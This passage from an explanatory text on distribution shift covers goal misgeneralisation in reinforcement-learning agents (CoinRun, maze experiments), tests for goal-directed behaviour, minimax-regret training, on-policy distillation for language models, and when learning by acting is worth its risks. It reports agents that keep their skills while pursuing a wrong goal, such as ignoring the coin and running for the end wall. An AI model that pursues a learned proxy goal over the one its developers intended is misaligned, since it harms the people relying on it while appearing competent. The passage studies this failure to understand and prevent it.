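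A little variation is not always enough. In a maze game, agents that had always found cheese in the top right corner went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Letting the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner helped more as the region grew, but the agents kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

Another maze experiment closely resembles the red squares case. Agents learned to reach a yellow line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the yellow gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training had made colour matter more than shape, so the preference for colour came from the agents' inductive bias.

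Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, and distinguish it from a loss of skill. To make the distinction precise, they compare two explanations of a path τ through the environment. $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ is the probability of the path if an agent is pursuing some goal, averaged over possible goals, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ is its probability under simple fixed reactions to what is nearby. A policy misgeneralises its goal if its reward in the new environment is low but, on average,

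$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

In a simple grid, this test gave a 99.99% chance that an agent was pursuing a goal when its path led efficiently to the goal's old position, and about 7% when the path mostly wandered. The calculation becomes impractical in large environments, and its result depends on which goals the researcher lists. The distinction still matters, because a policy that has kept its skills can do more harm than one that gets stuck.

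The agents' internal estimates did not predict their behaviour either. A PPO agent contains a critic, which estimates future reward, and an actor, which chooses actions. In CoinRun, the critic gave its highest values near the end wall, and the coin made no clear difference to them. When Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable, the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it reached it, although the critic gave higher values to staying beside it.

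Later researchers tried to make better use of rare levels that separate the goals. If the coin is elsewhere in one level in 10,000, ignoring it lowers the average score by only 0.001 points out of a possible 10, so ordinary training does little to correct the agent. In 2025, Karim Abdel Sadek, Matthew Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues studied training that instead minimises the largest shortfall from the best possible score, much as group DRO concentrates on the worst group. They proved that an agent which nearly achieves this cannot misgeneralise its goal in their setting. Practical versions were more robust than ordinary training in simple grid worlds, though they did not always find such a policy. The method can only choose among levels the game can generate, so someone still has to program the game to vary the coin's position.

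### Language models that learn from their own answers

Each word a language model writes becomes part of its next input, so training it on other people's text is a form of behavioural cloning. In on-policy distillation, which Thinking Machines Lab described in 2025, a student model writes its own answers and a stronger teacher model scores each word. This resembles DAgger, with the teacher as the expert. The student gets corrections partway through its own mistakes, which might never appear in the teacher's answers.

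Reinforcement learning also trains a model on its own answers. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025), Tianzhe Chu and colleagues trained models on a card game in which the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, then tested them with those cards worth 11, 12 and 13. The instructions always stated the current values. Reinforcement learning improved performance under the new values, while fine-tuning on recorded answers made it worse. But "count these cards as 10" and "use the stated values" both gave the right answer in training, so the rewards could not separate them. The benefit must have come from a different inductive bias, which may not favour the wanted rule in another task. Reinforcement learning on Baines and colleagues' ambiguous voyages (2026) likewise rewarded both motives equally.

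### When the risk is worth taking

Acting can settle which rule is right only if some action leads to a case where the candidate rules differ and something reveals the right answer there. The racing game met both conditions, because the learner steered towards the edge of the track and the expert could say how to steer back. In CoinRun, no action led to such a case, so the developer had to change the levels. A developer can check the first condition before training by listing the cases where the rules differ and asking whether the learner could reach each one.

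The value of the information also has to exceed the harm done in getting it. Suppose a clone falls off the track three times a lap, and 15 laps of DAgger would stop the falls. Even if the learner falls three times on every training lap, that is 45 falls, and after another 15 laps the training will have prevented as many. A real car could kill someone on its first bad lap, so it should practise in a simulator or with a driver ready to take over. DAgger allows the expert to control some of the steps during data collection, which reduces the risk but also produces fewer of the learner's own mistakes.

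Learning by acting would be a poor choice for the mushroom eater. In the second forest, where 3% of the mushrooms without the trait are poisonous, eating 100 of them would cause about three poisonings and a loss of about 3,000. The eater would also learn nothing about the mushrooms it threw away. An expert could identify the same 100 mushrooms without anyone eating them, and this would be better as long as the expert charged less than 30 per mushroom.
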